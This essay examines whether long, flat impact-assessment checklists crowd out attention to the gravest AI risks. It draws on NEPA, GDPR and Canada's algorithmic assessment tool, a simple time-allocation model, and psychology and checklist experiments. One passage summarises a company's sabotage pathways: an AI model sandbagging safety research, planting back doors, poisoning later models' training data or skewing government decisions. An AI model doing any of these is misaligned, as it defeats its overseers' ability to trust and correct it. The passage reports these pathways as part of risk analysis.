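# Whether exhaustive impact checklists crowd out attention to the gravest AI risks

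## What impact checklists are and what the objection to them claims

An impact assessment is a structured written study, made before or during a project, of the harms the project may cause and how to reduce them. The United States has required such studies for major federal projects since 1970, and organisations now write them for data processing and AI systems too. Many are checklists, which are sets of standard questions that an organisation reuses across projects. The questions can be boxes to tick or open prompts, and some come with a rule, such as "consult management if the answer is yes".

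Critics object that long checklists that treat every harm alike spread effort thin, get filled with stock text and leave the worst risks poorly examined. Others worry that a short list of grave risks will leave out the one that matters.

### Who writes an assessment, and for what decision

The assessor is the person or team that fills in the assessment. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), that is usually the federal agency with the power to approve the project. When a group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil, the assessor was the Surface Transportation Board. In August 2021 the Board released an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, according to Howe's *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review* (2025). That December it approved the line, concluding that the economic and transport benefits outweighed the environmental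 harm. The Board used its own study to make that decision, and judges read the study only after environmental groups and a Colorado county sued.

Privacy assessments have a smaller audience. Suppose a hospital wants to run patient records through new software. If this is likely to put people's rights at high risk, Article 35 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, *Data protection impact assessment*, requires the hospital to assess the effects before it starts and to take the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. The assessment helps the hospital decide whether to go ahead and with what safeguards. The regulator also reads it if the hospital finds a high risk that it cannot adequately reduce. The hospital must then bring the risk to the regulator, as the HDPA, Greece's data protection authority, explains. The European Data Protection Board announced a standard EU form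 for these assessments in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026).

Canada's federal government has one of the most explicit impact checklists for AI. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, and covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the senior official in charge of the programme to complete the assessment and publish the results before the system goes live. The answers add up to a score that places the system in one of four impact levels. The level determines the required safeguards, including the type of peer review and how far humans must take part in decisions.

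### Flat checklists and tiered assessments

A flat checklist requires the same depth of answer for every item, regardless of severity. In a tiered assessment, the assessor screens many risks briefly and studies a few in depth. In an early step called scoping, someone decides which impacts to study closely and which to drop.

Imagine a company with a new general-purpose model, twelve pages to fill and six harms to cover. All six appear among the present and feared harms of AI that Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, list at the start of their review. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that does as well as people or better on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.)

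| Harm | Flat checklist | Tiered assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination by sex or race | 2 pages | ½ page |
| Racist, sexist or homophobic output | 2 pages | ½ page |
| Sexual deepfakes made without consent | 2 pages | ½ page |
| Disinformation campaigns | 2 pages | ½ page |
| Cyberattacks | 2 pages | ½ page, then 3 more |
| Help with making a pathogen | 2 pages | ½ page, then 6 more |

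Both versions are twelve pages long, but one has six and a half pages on the pathogen and the other has two. The drawback of the first is that a risk like disinformation gets only half a page, and if that half page is wrong, nobody comes back to check it.

NEPA's tiers sort whole projects rather than the harms within each one. *The NEPA Process* (2026), a government flowchart, shows that an agency can exclude a routine action altogether, write a short environmental assessment, or write a full statement. The assessment has a limit of 75 pages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*. A full statement can still give every harm the same treatment, even though US regulators long forbade "encyclopedic" statements in a part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) that has since been rescinded.

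Canada's tool also sorts whole systems, and only after the assessor has answered the common questions. The questions carry different weights, but the whole section on impacts, which covers harm to rights, health and livelihoods, is worth only 52 of the 169 risk points. A system that scored the maximum there and zero elsewhere would get 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". No real system would score quite like that, but this example shows how a total can hide a severe item even when the assessor is careful.

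Flat forms seem to have been the norm in AI, at least a few years ago. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) mapped 16 frameworks from governments, companies and non-profits. Thirteen of them relied on questionnaires or similar forms, which developers typically filled in. The researchers found only one, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in which later questions could change depending on earlier answers.

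Scoping gives a lot of power to whoever does it. In the Utah case, an appeals court threw out the Board's approval, ruling that the Board had not looked closely enough at the extra oil drilling and refining the railway would bring. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2025 and told courts to defer to agencies about which effects to study. So a statement can run to 3,600 pages and still give little space to the effects its opponents sued over.

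### Four claims inside the objection

The objection bundles together four claims, and each needs its own test.

1. *Assessors spread effort evenly over the list.* To check this, one would log the hours that assessors spend on each item and compare them with an independent ranking of the items by severity. Page counts are easier to get but a poor stand-in for hours. One reason to expect evenness is partition dependence, the tendency of people to spread probability or money fairly evenly over whatever categories a list shows them.

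2. *Answers turn into boilerplate*, meaning stock text that someone could paste unchanged into the assessment of a different project. The test is to compare assessments of unrelated projects and see whether the shared text grows with the length of the form. Finding stock text in long forms isn't enough, since short forms may attract it too. The suspected cause is checklist fatigue, a decline in care as checklists grow longer or more numerous.

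3. *The gravest risk gets a worse analysis than it would on a shorter list.* This is crowding out in the strict sense: the other items make the analysis of the grave one worse. The cleanest test is an experiment in which assessors study the same system with either a long or a short list, assigned at random, and the grave risk is on both. Judges who don't know which list an assessor had then grade that one analysis. Some groups should have a fixed time and others as long as they like, because a longer list with a budget to match need not take anything away from its worst item.

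4. *Readers miss the gravest risk in the finished document.* Here the passage on the grave risk should stay the same word for word while the amount of material around it varies. Decision-makers then name the worst risk and say whether they would approve the project. The relevant bias is the dilution effect: irrelevant information makes people give less weight to the relevant information beside it.

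One of these claims can be true while another is false. An assessor who pastes stock text into sixty minor items might even save an afternoon for the gravest one. And an excellent analysis on page 2,900 does little good if the official stops reading at page 40. The third claim matters most to the objection and is the hardest to test, because testing it requires knowing what the same people would have written with a different list. Page counts and measures of copied text are much easier to collect, but they are only indirect evidence about it.

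All of this assumes some agreement on which risks are gravest. Here the term means risks whose harm would be catastrophic and whose likelihood is not negligible, but both who gets to decide that and what "catastrophic" means are in dispute. Koessler and Schuett use the word for harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. They also discuss a 2023 risk matrix for AI, by the researcher Khlaaf, in which the top grade, also called "catastrophic", includes a death or a significant loss of assets. An assessor using that matrix would give a pandemic and a ruined data centre the same grade. Koessler and Schuett suggest adding a higher grade, "global".

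### Categories and pathways

A "shorter list" can mean fewer risk categories or fewer pathways. A risk category is a kind of harm, such as biological weapons or discrimination. A pathway is one concrete way a harm in that category could happen. An assessment can cover few categories but many pathways, or the reverse.

Some assessments by companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are both narrow and broad. These companies typically publish a system card with each model, describing its tests and known hazards. Some also publish a risk report, a written argument about how much catastrophic risk remains given the company's models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, covers only four categories, which the company says is to avoid spreading itself thin. But for one category, sabotage by an AI model, Anthropic examines eight numbered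 pathways and adds a section on others. The eight include a model quietly doing poor work on safety research, planting back doors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and skewing decisions inside a major government.

The impact section of Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, has 20 questions to cover rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests, ecosystems and several other matters, or perhaps two or three on each.

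Cutting categories from a checklist doesn't ensure that assessors find the pathways in those that remain. Anthropic had a section on automated research, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

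Koessler and Schuett point out that the more finely an assessor describes risks, the more entries there are and the lower each one rates on likelihood and consequence. If an assessor splits a 1% risk into ten equally likely pathways that exclude one another, each pathway has a likelihood of only 0.1%. Someone who ranks every entry on one scale could then pass over all ten.

### Other reasons an assessment might be poor

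Even if long assessments turn out to be worse on the gravest risks, their length might not be the cause. There are at least four other possible explanations.

Fear of lawsuits is the explanation for long impact statements with the most prominent backer. In the Utah opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that courts had blocked or slowed many projects, driving "litigation-averse agencies" to write ever longer statements. Dobkin (2025), in *NEPA Narrowed*, also blames litigation for the growing scope and complexity of reviews. If they are right, the length is partly a result of agencies writing for a future judge, and so is any weakness in the analysis. Kavanaugh was defending a ruling, though, not measuring the effect of lawsuits. A fair test would compare assessments that courts can review with similar ones that they can't.

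Weak incentives would produce bad work on a checklist of any length, because an assessor who gains nothing by finding a hazard can skimp on even three questions. Koessler and Schuett expect that employees who find a checklist annoying may ignore it or apply it superficially.

Lack of expertise is another possible cause. The same review warns that people who don't know the technique or the subject may produce results that give a false sense of security. In a small example of this, Canada's instructions tell assessors who don't know the answer to a question to pick the option with the lowest score, so on risk questions, not knowing the answer counts as low risk. Halving the number of questions would not fix this problem.

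Finally, assessors may have no power to stop the project, and those who expect their findings to change nothing have little reason to investigate thoroughly. Kavanaugh called NEPA "purely procedural". An agency has to study the environmental harm but may then decide that other values outweigh it. Koessler and Schuett make a related point about companies, which may find it easier and cheaper to carry out an assessment than to act on its results.

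A randomised experiment can vary the length of the list while holding these four things fixed. That is mostly impossible when comparing existing documents, because a long assessment is likely to come from a large and contested project, where lawyers also do the most work.

### The case for having a checklist anyway

The objection compares a long checklist with a short one in the hands of a careful assessor. Defenders of checklists reply that many organisations might otherwise give large risks almost no thought, because the problem is hard and nobody has much to gain by raising it. Even a box-ticking exercise could improve on that. Both sides could be right, and finding out would require a third group in the experiment, with no checklist.

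Koessler and Schuett chose ten risk assessment techniques from more than a hundred, starting with an international standard and adding techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They gave checklists the mildest of their three endorsements, "encouraged". They gave the strongest to risk typologies and taxonomies, which sort known risks into categories and can expose gaps.

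They expected checklists to save time through reuse, involve all employees in judging risk, and build a culture in which people try to minimise risk in everyday work. They also expected extra workload, superficial answers and a tendency to miss "unknown unknowns". More open-ended prompts would help with that last problem but would demand more expertise from the user. They advised keeping checklists "as short and simple as possible".

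This is an informed expectation, since the two researchers reviewed techniques and did not run a trial. They meant checklists for frequent decisions, such as whether to publish a piece of research, that could together have a substantial effect on catastrophic risk. For novel and complex questions, they recommended using several techniques at once. They wanted checklists to be short, but they warned against studying catastrophic risks in isolation, because ordinary risks can contribute to them. For example, a company that expects financial difficulties might be tempted to cut back its safety work. An assessor who had left financial difficulties off the list as too minor would miss this source of risk.

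## Theory: how the length of a list could change attention to its worst item

Leaving an item off a checklist frees time for the others, but the missing item may be the one that mattered. A small model lets us compare these two effects. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from real assessments, so the useful part is how the results change with the assumptions.

### A fixed budget of hours

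Suppose an assessor has T hours for the whole assessment. One risk on the list is grave, and the plan for controlling it has a key flaw, such as a safeguard that doesn't work. If the assessor spends t hours on that risk, the chance of finding the flaw is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/20)

This describes a search in which each hour has the same chance, a little under 5%, of exposing a flaw that the assessor hasn't yet found. The chance of having found the flaw reaches one half after about 14 hours. Early hours raise this chance much more than late ones. The first ten add 39 percentage points, while the ten after the fiftieth add only 3.

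| List | Total hours | Hours on the grave risk | Chance of finding its flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 risks, equal time | 100 | 25 | 0.71 |
| 10 risks, equal time | 100 | 10 | 0.39 |
| 20 risks, equal time | 100 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 40 risks, equal time | 100 | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| 40 risks, half the time reserved for the grave one | 100 | 50 | 0.92 |
| 40 risks, equal time | 1,000 | 25 | 0.71 |

Going from four risks to forty cuts the chance of finding the flaw from 0.71 to 0.12, although the assessor is just as skilled and the flaw is no harder to find. This is crowding out in the strict sense. It disappears if the budget grows to 1,000 hours, because each risk then gets 25 hours again, or if the assessor reserves half of the original 100 hours for the grave risk and divides the rest among the other 39. So crowding out requires both a fixed budget and an assessor who divides the hours without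 regard to severity.

Most of the loss comes from the first few additions. Lengthening the list from four risks to ten lowers the chance of catching the flaw by 32 percentage points, while lengthening it from twenty to forty lowers it by only 10. An organisation that trimmed a forty-item form to twenty would still have only a 22% chance of catching the flaw.

If each of the forty risks had one flaw and all the flaws mattered equally, splitting the time equally would find the most flaws, 4.7 on average, compared with 3.3 when half the time goes to one risk. Reserving half the time for the grave risk becomes the best choice when its flaw matters about 11 times as much as each of the others. Once it matters more than about 148 times as much, the best choice is to spend all 100 hours on that risk. Many people would say that a pandemic outweighs a minor harm by far more than 148 times. But this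 calculation applies only if the assessor already knows which risk is the grave one.

### When the short list omits the grave risk

Now let q be the probability that whoever writes the four-item list leaves the grave risk off it. Assume that nobody ever finds a flaw in an omitted risk, and that the list of forty always includes the grave one. The short list then finds the flaw with probability (1 − q) × 0.7135, and the flat list of forty finds it with probability 0.1175. The two are equal when

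q = 1 − 0.1175/0.7135 ≈ 0.84

If assessors divide their time equally among the items, a four-item list could therefore omit the grave risk five times out of six and still do about as well as a forty-item list. But if the assessor with forty items reserves half the time for the right one, the chance rises to 0.92, which is higher than the four-item list achieves with equal time, even if that list never omits the grave risk.

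The break-even point depends heavily on how hard the flaw is to find. If the 20 in the formula were 2, so that a couple of hours would usually be enough, an assessor using the flat list of forty would find the flaw 71% of the time, and the break-even q would fall to 0.29. If it were 200, the break-even q would be 0.89. Long flat lists therefore work best for hazards that an assessor can spot quickly once someone has mentioned them, and worst for those that take weeks of work.

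Several other assumptions matter too:

- An omitted risk stays hidden for ever. This favours the long list. If an assessor with the short list had at least a 12% chance of finding the flaw in an omitted risk anyway, the short list would do at least as well for every value of q.
- The long list always includes the grave risk. This favours the long list as well, since forty items can also miss something.
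- Work on one risk doesn't help with another. This favours the short list. In practice an assessor who has studied how outsiders could break into a laboratory's computers has already done part of the work on theft of its pathogen data.
- The search starts at once. If the assessor needed three hours of background reading for each risk, the flat list of forty would find nothing at all.

### Why assessors might split their time evenly

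The case against long lists depends on the equal split, and the main psychological reason to expect one is partition dependence. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) studied a common procedure in which an analyst divides the future into events that don't overlap and together cover every possibility, and someone else judges the probability of each. They found that people's judgments lean towards equal probabilities for whichever events the analyst chose. They explain this by saying that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every event the same probability, and adjust too little for what they know.

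Suppose the evidence alone would lead an assessor to attribute 10% of the total danger to biological weapons. An equal split across categories gives a starting point of 25% on a list of four and 2.5% on a list of forty. If the assessor moves only halfway toward 10%, the answer is 17.5% with the short list and about 6% with the long one. The halfway figure is an assumption, but any incomplete adjustment would leave the first answer above 10% and the second below it.

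An assessor's time is limited, so it matters whether people show a similar bias when they allocate resources. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reports that they do when dividing up money or choices. *Partition Dependence in Financial Aid Distribution to Income Categories* (Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020) describes one experiment in which graduate students said how a university should distribute financial aid among families of different incomes. Their answers depended on where the researchers had arbitrarily drawn the lines between income groups.

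The effect has held up fairly well, with some exceptions. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four earlier studies and found support for it, but it depended more on context than they had expected. Their sample was 603 Americans, according to Peer Community In, which organised the review. Zax, Bass and colleagues ran three experiments in which 300 participants chose sweets from several bowls, and found no clear sign that the grouping affected the choice. So people do tend to split probability or money evenly, but not always. That they would split working hours the same way is an inference. An assessor who knows a lot about pathogens may well ignore the layout of the form.

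### Irrelevant detail and rare flaws

The dilution effect concerns the people who read the finished assessment. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described it in 1981, after asking people to predict how a stranger would behave. Adding irrelevant details to useful information, such as a group the stranger belonged to, made the predictions less extreme. Other researchers later found the same effect in the judgments of professional auditors.

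This result could arise if readers average evidence when they should add it up. For example, a reader might score passages from 0 (reassuring) to 10 (alarming), with 5 as neutral. If they read only a section on pathogens that scores 9, their overall impression is 9. If they also read three neutral sections, the average drops to 6, although those sections give no reason to worry less about pathogens.

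Psychologists disagree about what causes dilution. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of it to the rules of ordinary conversation, in which people assume that what they are told is relevant and try to use it. If that is right, an official form could make dilution worse, because readers would suppose that each item was there for a reason. Clear labels on the minor items might then help. Peters and Rothbart offer a different explanation in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. In their two experiments, irrelevant details mattered because they made the person seem a worse example of the category, and details that fitted the stereotype could remove or reverse the effect. It is hard to say what counts as a "typical" detail in a 300-page risk assessment, so this explanation gives no general prediction about length.

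Research on visual search suggests that assessors themselves may be more likely to miss a serious flaw on a long list. If only one item has such a flaw, that is one in four on the short list and one in forty on the long one, and people are bad at finding things that rarely turn up. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. According to Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and his colleagues proposed that after many empty pictures, people give up sooner on each new one.

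Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They had 20 young adults each search 1,400 pictures for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and food. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without that option, the miss rate rose from 10% when half the pictures contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. With it, the miss rates were 4% and 10%, and the remaining effect of rarity was not statistically significant. An assessor who can go back and rewrite an answer is more like the participants who could reverse theirs.

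Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to evidence cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback about which parts of the picture the searcher hadn't looked at. Data from about 200 million searches in the mobile game Airport Scanner show the same pattern. Players found the rarest items 27% of the time and items that appeared in more than 1% of bags 92% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

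Becker and colleagues found a way to help people spot rare targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only a tenth of the pictures had one. Mixing in 50 extra pictures, with feedback after each, made the students better at finding the T in the ordinary ones. Further experiments suggested that this worked because targets seemed more common, and that the benefit was greatest for targets like the ones in the extra pictures. An organisation could try planting known flaws in practice assessments, but this might train people to find only familiar flaws.

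Telling people what matters most may help as well. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, searchers found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. This slightly supports weighting a checklist by severity. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

Looking at a picture for three seconds is very different from spending two days on a safety argument. The search experiments are a better guide to quick yes-or-no screening than to deep study. Tiered assessments begin with such screening, so they too could miss a grave risk in this way before the deep study starts.

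### Out of sight, out of mind

The best-known evidence in favour of long lists comes from an experiment about cars that won't start. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published it in 1978, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. The researchers drew a fault tree, a diagram that organises the ways something can go wrong into branches. The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief such as vandalism, and "All Other Problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

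Two other groups of students saw trees that lacked three of the six main branches. The missing causes now belonged under "other", so its share should have risen by the amount that students with the full tree had given to those causes, but it rose much less. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who judged, and what was missing | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" as it should have been | "Other" as judged |
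| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students; starting system, ignition and mischief missing | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine missing | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition and mischief missing | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

With the first shortened tree, the students moved only about a sixth of the removed causes' share into "other". They gave most of the rest to the causes still listed, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A second study found that people who saw shortened trees also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. A short list could therefore hide one of a project's dangers and also make the whole project look safer.

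Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, but their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that, moving about 40% of the missing share. Expertise seems to reduce the problem without solving it. This fits *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

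These results give some support to the model's harsh assumption about omitted risks. Adding a line for "other risks" to a four-item list probably won't make up for much of what is missing. The results aren't a direct test, though, because the participants estimated shares of a total and weren't given time or a reason to look for missing branches. An assessor with 100 hours and a duty to find omissions might do better.

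### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler built a general theory around findings like these. In *Support Theory* (1994), they proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Two descriptions of exactly the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out the formula. Each description A has some degree of support s(A), the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If either A or B must be true, the judged probability of A is

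P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose A is a general description, such as "a serious accident", and A₁ and A₂ are two specific kinds that together make up all of A. The theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The first inequality means that naming the specific kinds gives at least as much support as the general description. The second means that judging each kind separately and adding the results gives at least as much support as naming them together. Naming a possibility can remind people of something they had forgotten or make something they already had in mind more vivid.

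For example, suppose "a serious accident" has support of 2 and "no serious accident" has support of 8. The judged probability of an accident is 2/10, or 20%. Now suppose the facts stay the same but the description changes. If naming three specific kinds of accident raises the support for an accident to 3, the probability becomes 3/11, or 27%. If describing the many ways things could go well instead raises the support for no accident to 12, the probability falls to 2/14, or 14%.

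Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 junior doctors at Stanford, who read a description of a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors, chosen at random, judged the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same choices plus three more named diagnoses, including appendicitis. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Those with the long list gave the same possibilities, now split between the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above", a total of 69%.

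The experiment also supports the opposite side. Gastroenteritis was on both lists, and its average probability fell from 31% to 16% when the list got longer. Adding a grave risk that was missing from the short list should make people take it more seriously, but adding *other* risks to a list that already includes it should make it seem less likely. So support theory supports naming the gravest risk, but not long lists in general.

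Naming possibilities can affect decisions too. The same researchers gave 148 medical students a case of fever and headache in a woman with lupus, an autoimmune disease. Both versions of the case said that many diagnoses were possible, but one named only sinusitis, while the other named sinusitis and four more, including an infection inside the skull. Of the students who read the shorter list, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the longer one.

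However, paying more attention to an outcome can also lead people to overestimate its probability. In another part of the study, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four average probabilities added up to 164%, and each group overestimated its outcome compared with the rates in the medical literature. Slovic and colleagues similarly warn that discussing a remote hazard of a new technology can make it seem more dangerous, whatever the evidence. A checklist of forty vivid harms could leave its readers too worried about most of them.

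### When a longer list hurts the worst item, and when it helps

In theory, a longer checklist crowds out attention to a grave risk when a short list would also have included that risk, the assessor has fixed hours and divides them evenly among the items, and the flaw behind the risk takes a lot of work to find. The harm should be worst when the extra items are unrelated to the grave risk, because the assessor then spends time on them without learning anything about it. Readers would add to the harm if they assumed that every item deserves similar weight.

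The theory predicts that a longer list will do better when people would probably have forgotten the grave risk and can recognise the problem quickly once they see it listed. A longer list should also do better if it brings a larger budget or more specialists, or if the added items are causes of the grave risk.

The content of the extra rows can matter more than their number. Suppose ten rows, each on a different pathway to a pathogen release, replace the one row on pathogens in the flat list of forty. The list now has 49 rows, and with equal time for each, pathogens get about 20 of the 100 hours, up from 2.5. If all that work helps to find the flaw, the chance of finding it rises from 0.12 to 0.64. But if the flaw lies on a single pathway and work on the other nine doesn't help, the chance is only 0.10, slightly lower than before. Splitting a category is useful to the extent that its pathways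 share causes or safeguards.

A tiered assessment can do better than a flat list of either forty or four risks if scoping picks the right risk often enough. Suppose the assessor reserves half the hours for one of forty risks. If that choice is wrong, the grave risk gets about 1.3 hours. To do better than a flat list of forty, the assessor has to choose correctly only about one time in fifteen. To do better than a four-item list that always includes the grave risk, the assessor has to choose correctly about 76% of the time.

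## Controlled experiments on checklists with auditors, programmers and AI developers

In theory, extra items weaken the analysis of the gravest risk when assessors have fixed hours and that risk takes work to find. Experiments have barely tested this. Most compare people with and without a checklist, or give everyone a form and ask what they thought of it. The closest to a direct test is a programming experiment that varied the length of a checklist and kept the flaws the same.

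### Programmers looking for planted flaws

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 software developers, most of them professionals, to review 160 lines of code for registering new users of a web service. The researchers had planted two security flaws. The code wrote users' passwords and email addresses, unencrypted, to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers randomly gave each developer one of four sets of instructions.

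| Instructions | Developers | Found the password leak | Found the outdated method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Developers found far more security problems when told to look for them. Those without this instruction found 12% of the planted flaws, and the three groups with it together found 54%. (The paper's headline figure, "eight times", compares odds, not percentages.) Adding a checklist of either length made no significant difference.

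Both lists covered the two planted flaws, but the 22-item list included questions irrelevant to this code, while the seven-item list had only relevant ones. The last two rows of the table are therefore a small test of crowding out, since only the number of other items changes. Developers with the long list found the password leak just as often as those with the short one. They found the outdated method 11 percentage points less often, but with groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points in favour of the long list to 33 points in favour of the short one. The experiment would have reliably detected only a gap of about 30 points or more, so it does not rule out an effect that would matter a lot in practice.

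There are other reasons why crowding out might not have shown up here. A 22-item checklist isn't very long, and the researchers had cut it down from an official one with 78. The developers also decided when they were finished, so the extra items didn't have to take time away from anything else. And of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 never completed it. If the less patient ones quit because the checklist was long, those who stayed would have been unusually careful.

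The developers' comments suggest why the checklists added so little. Those who missed the outdated method despite having a checklist mostly blamed a lack of knowledge. One of them had considered MD5 and decided it was a good choice. A checklist can remind a reviewer to examine the method, but the reviewer still has to know which methods are safe. For the password leak, eight developers said the checklist had made them recheck the code. Of the 76 developers with a checklist, 32 thought it had helped, and a few admitted ignoring it or reading it only after the review.

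Developers who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password leak, even after the researchers adjusted for experience and other differences. Time spent had no clear link to finding the outdated method. This fits the idea that time matters more for flaws that a reviewer has to trace through the code than for those that a knowledgeable reviewer recognises on sight. But the researchers didn't assign review time at random, so more conscientious developers may have both taken longer and been better at finding the leak.

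The plain instruction to look for security problems is in effect a checklist with one item, and it did about as well as the longer ones. This supports using short lists if whoever writes the instruction picks the right category. The experiment didn't test what happens when they pick the wrong one, because both planted flaws were security flaws. Developers concentrating on security might have missed a serious flaw of another kind.

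### Listing every threat or starting with the most valuable assets

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared two ways of searching for threats to a system that updates a vehicle's software through a phone app. The exhaustive method, STRIDE, is named after six kinds of attack, including spoofing and tampering. Analysts diagram the system, check each part for the relevant kinds of attack, and rank the threats at the end. In the other method, eSTRIDE, analysts first decide which assets are most important and what could go wrong with them, such as a loss of secrecy. They then follow those assets through the diagram and skip threats that don't affect them.

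A team of three industry experts used the exhaustive method, and a team of four started from the assets. Both teams had a training session and then up to six hours for the analysis.

| | Exhaustive | Assets first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threats written down | 27 | 13 |
| Threats backed by a realistic attack or a specific weakness | 12 | 13 |
| of these, high priority | 4 | 8 |
| of these, medium priority | 2 | 1 |
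| of these, low priority | 6 | 4 |

The team that started from the assets found all four high-priority threats that the exhaustive team found, and four more. But it missed or dismissed six medium- and low-priority threats that the exhaustive team found.

The exhaustive team finished about an hour early, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the four missing threats. It had also considered the places where those threats were and found nothing wrong. In one case it wrote, "Repudiation is not a problem." (Repudiation means that someone can deny having done something.) The team worked quickly and spent less time discussing how an attack could happen. Fifteen of its 27 entries had neither a realistic attack nor a specific weakness. One of them read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." This is boilerplate that would fit the assessment of almost any phone app. For the same threat,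 the other team described what data an attacker could collect and how they could use it.

If the method caused the difference, a long list can reduce attention to the gravest items even when people have time to spare, because they get used to answering each item quickly, which a larger budget wouldn't fix.

But this was one team against another, so the people may have mattered more than the method. The team that started from the assets had an extra member, a trainee. The exhaustive team's expert on the vehicle system arrived half an hour late for the last session, and the team started to hurry during this time. Some of the researchers had invented the method that did better, and the lead researcher assigned the priorities, although industry experts checked them. Tuma and colleagues warn that some of the differences may come from how the teams worked together. Two of them had earlier run a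 larger controlled experiment that found no significant differences, but it compared two versions of the exhaustive method.

Starting from the most valuable assets is a form of scoping, so it can fail in the same way. If the team had misjudged which assets were important, it would have followed the wrong ones through the diagram.

### Auditors and irrelevant facts

Auditors have long used official lists of warning signs for fraud, known as red flags. One US auditing standard listed 25 of them and its replacement listed 42, according to *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness Of SAS No. 99* (Moyes, 2007). In a 1986 study by Albrecht and Romney, audit partners considered only a third of the red flags significant predictors of fraud. The newer standard groups its red flags under incentive, opportunity and attitude, which Moyes presents as a way to keep auditors from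 treating them as a long list of unrelated clues.

*Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) reviews research on whether irrelevant facts lead auditors to give less weight to relevant ones, which is called the dilution effect. Hackenbrack (1992) gave auditors both relevant and irrelevant evidence about a company and asked how much its exposure to fraudulent reporting had changed. The irrelevant evidence made their answers less extreme. When the relevant evidence pointed to greater exposure, irrelevant facts that made the company look good or bad diluted it more than neutral ones did. This difference did not appear when the relevant evidence pointed to lower exposure.

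Later studies looked for ways to reduce the effect. Making auditors accountable for their judgments didn't help in experiments by Hoffman and Patton or by Glover. Glover found that time pressure did help, and Shelton found that managers and partners were less prone to dilution than less experienced auditors. So padding in an impact assessment might affect a busy, experienced official less than a conscientious junior one who reads every page.

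Eilifsen and colleagues tested another remedy, having auditors think in frequencies (how many clients out of a given number) instead of probabilities. Their first experiment had 108 participants, all auditing students, 70 of whom were also practising auditors. The participants estimated the likelihood of management fraud after reading three warning signs, and again after reading three more facts that experts had judged not to be signs of fraud.

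When the extra facts made the company look good, the average estimate fell by 25 percentage points among participants who used probabilities and by 8 points among those who used frequencies. The format made no significant difference when the extra facts were neutral or made the company look bad. Unfavourable facts had the opposite of a dilution effect on participants who used frequencies, raising their estimates by about 5 points.

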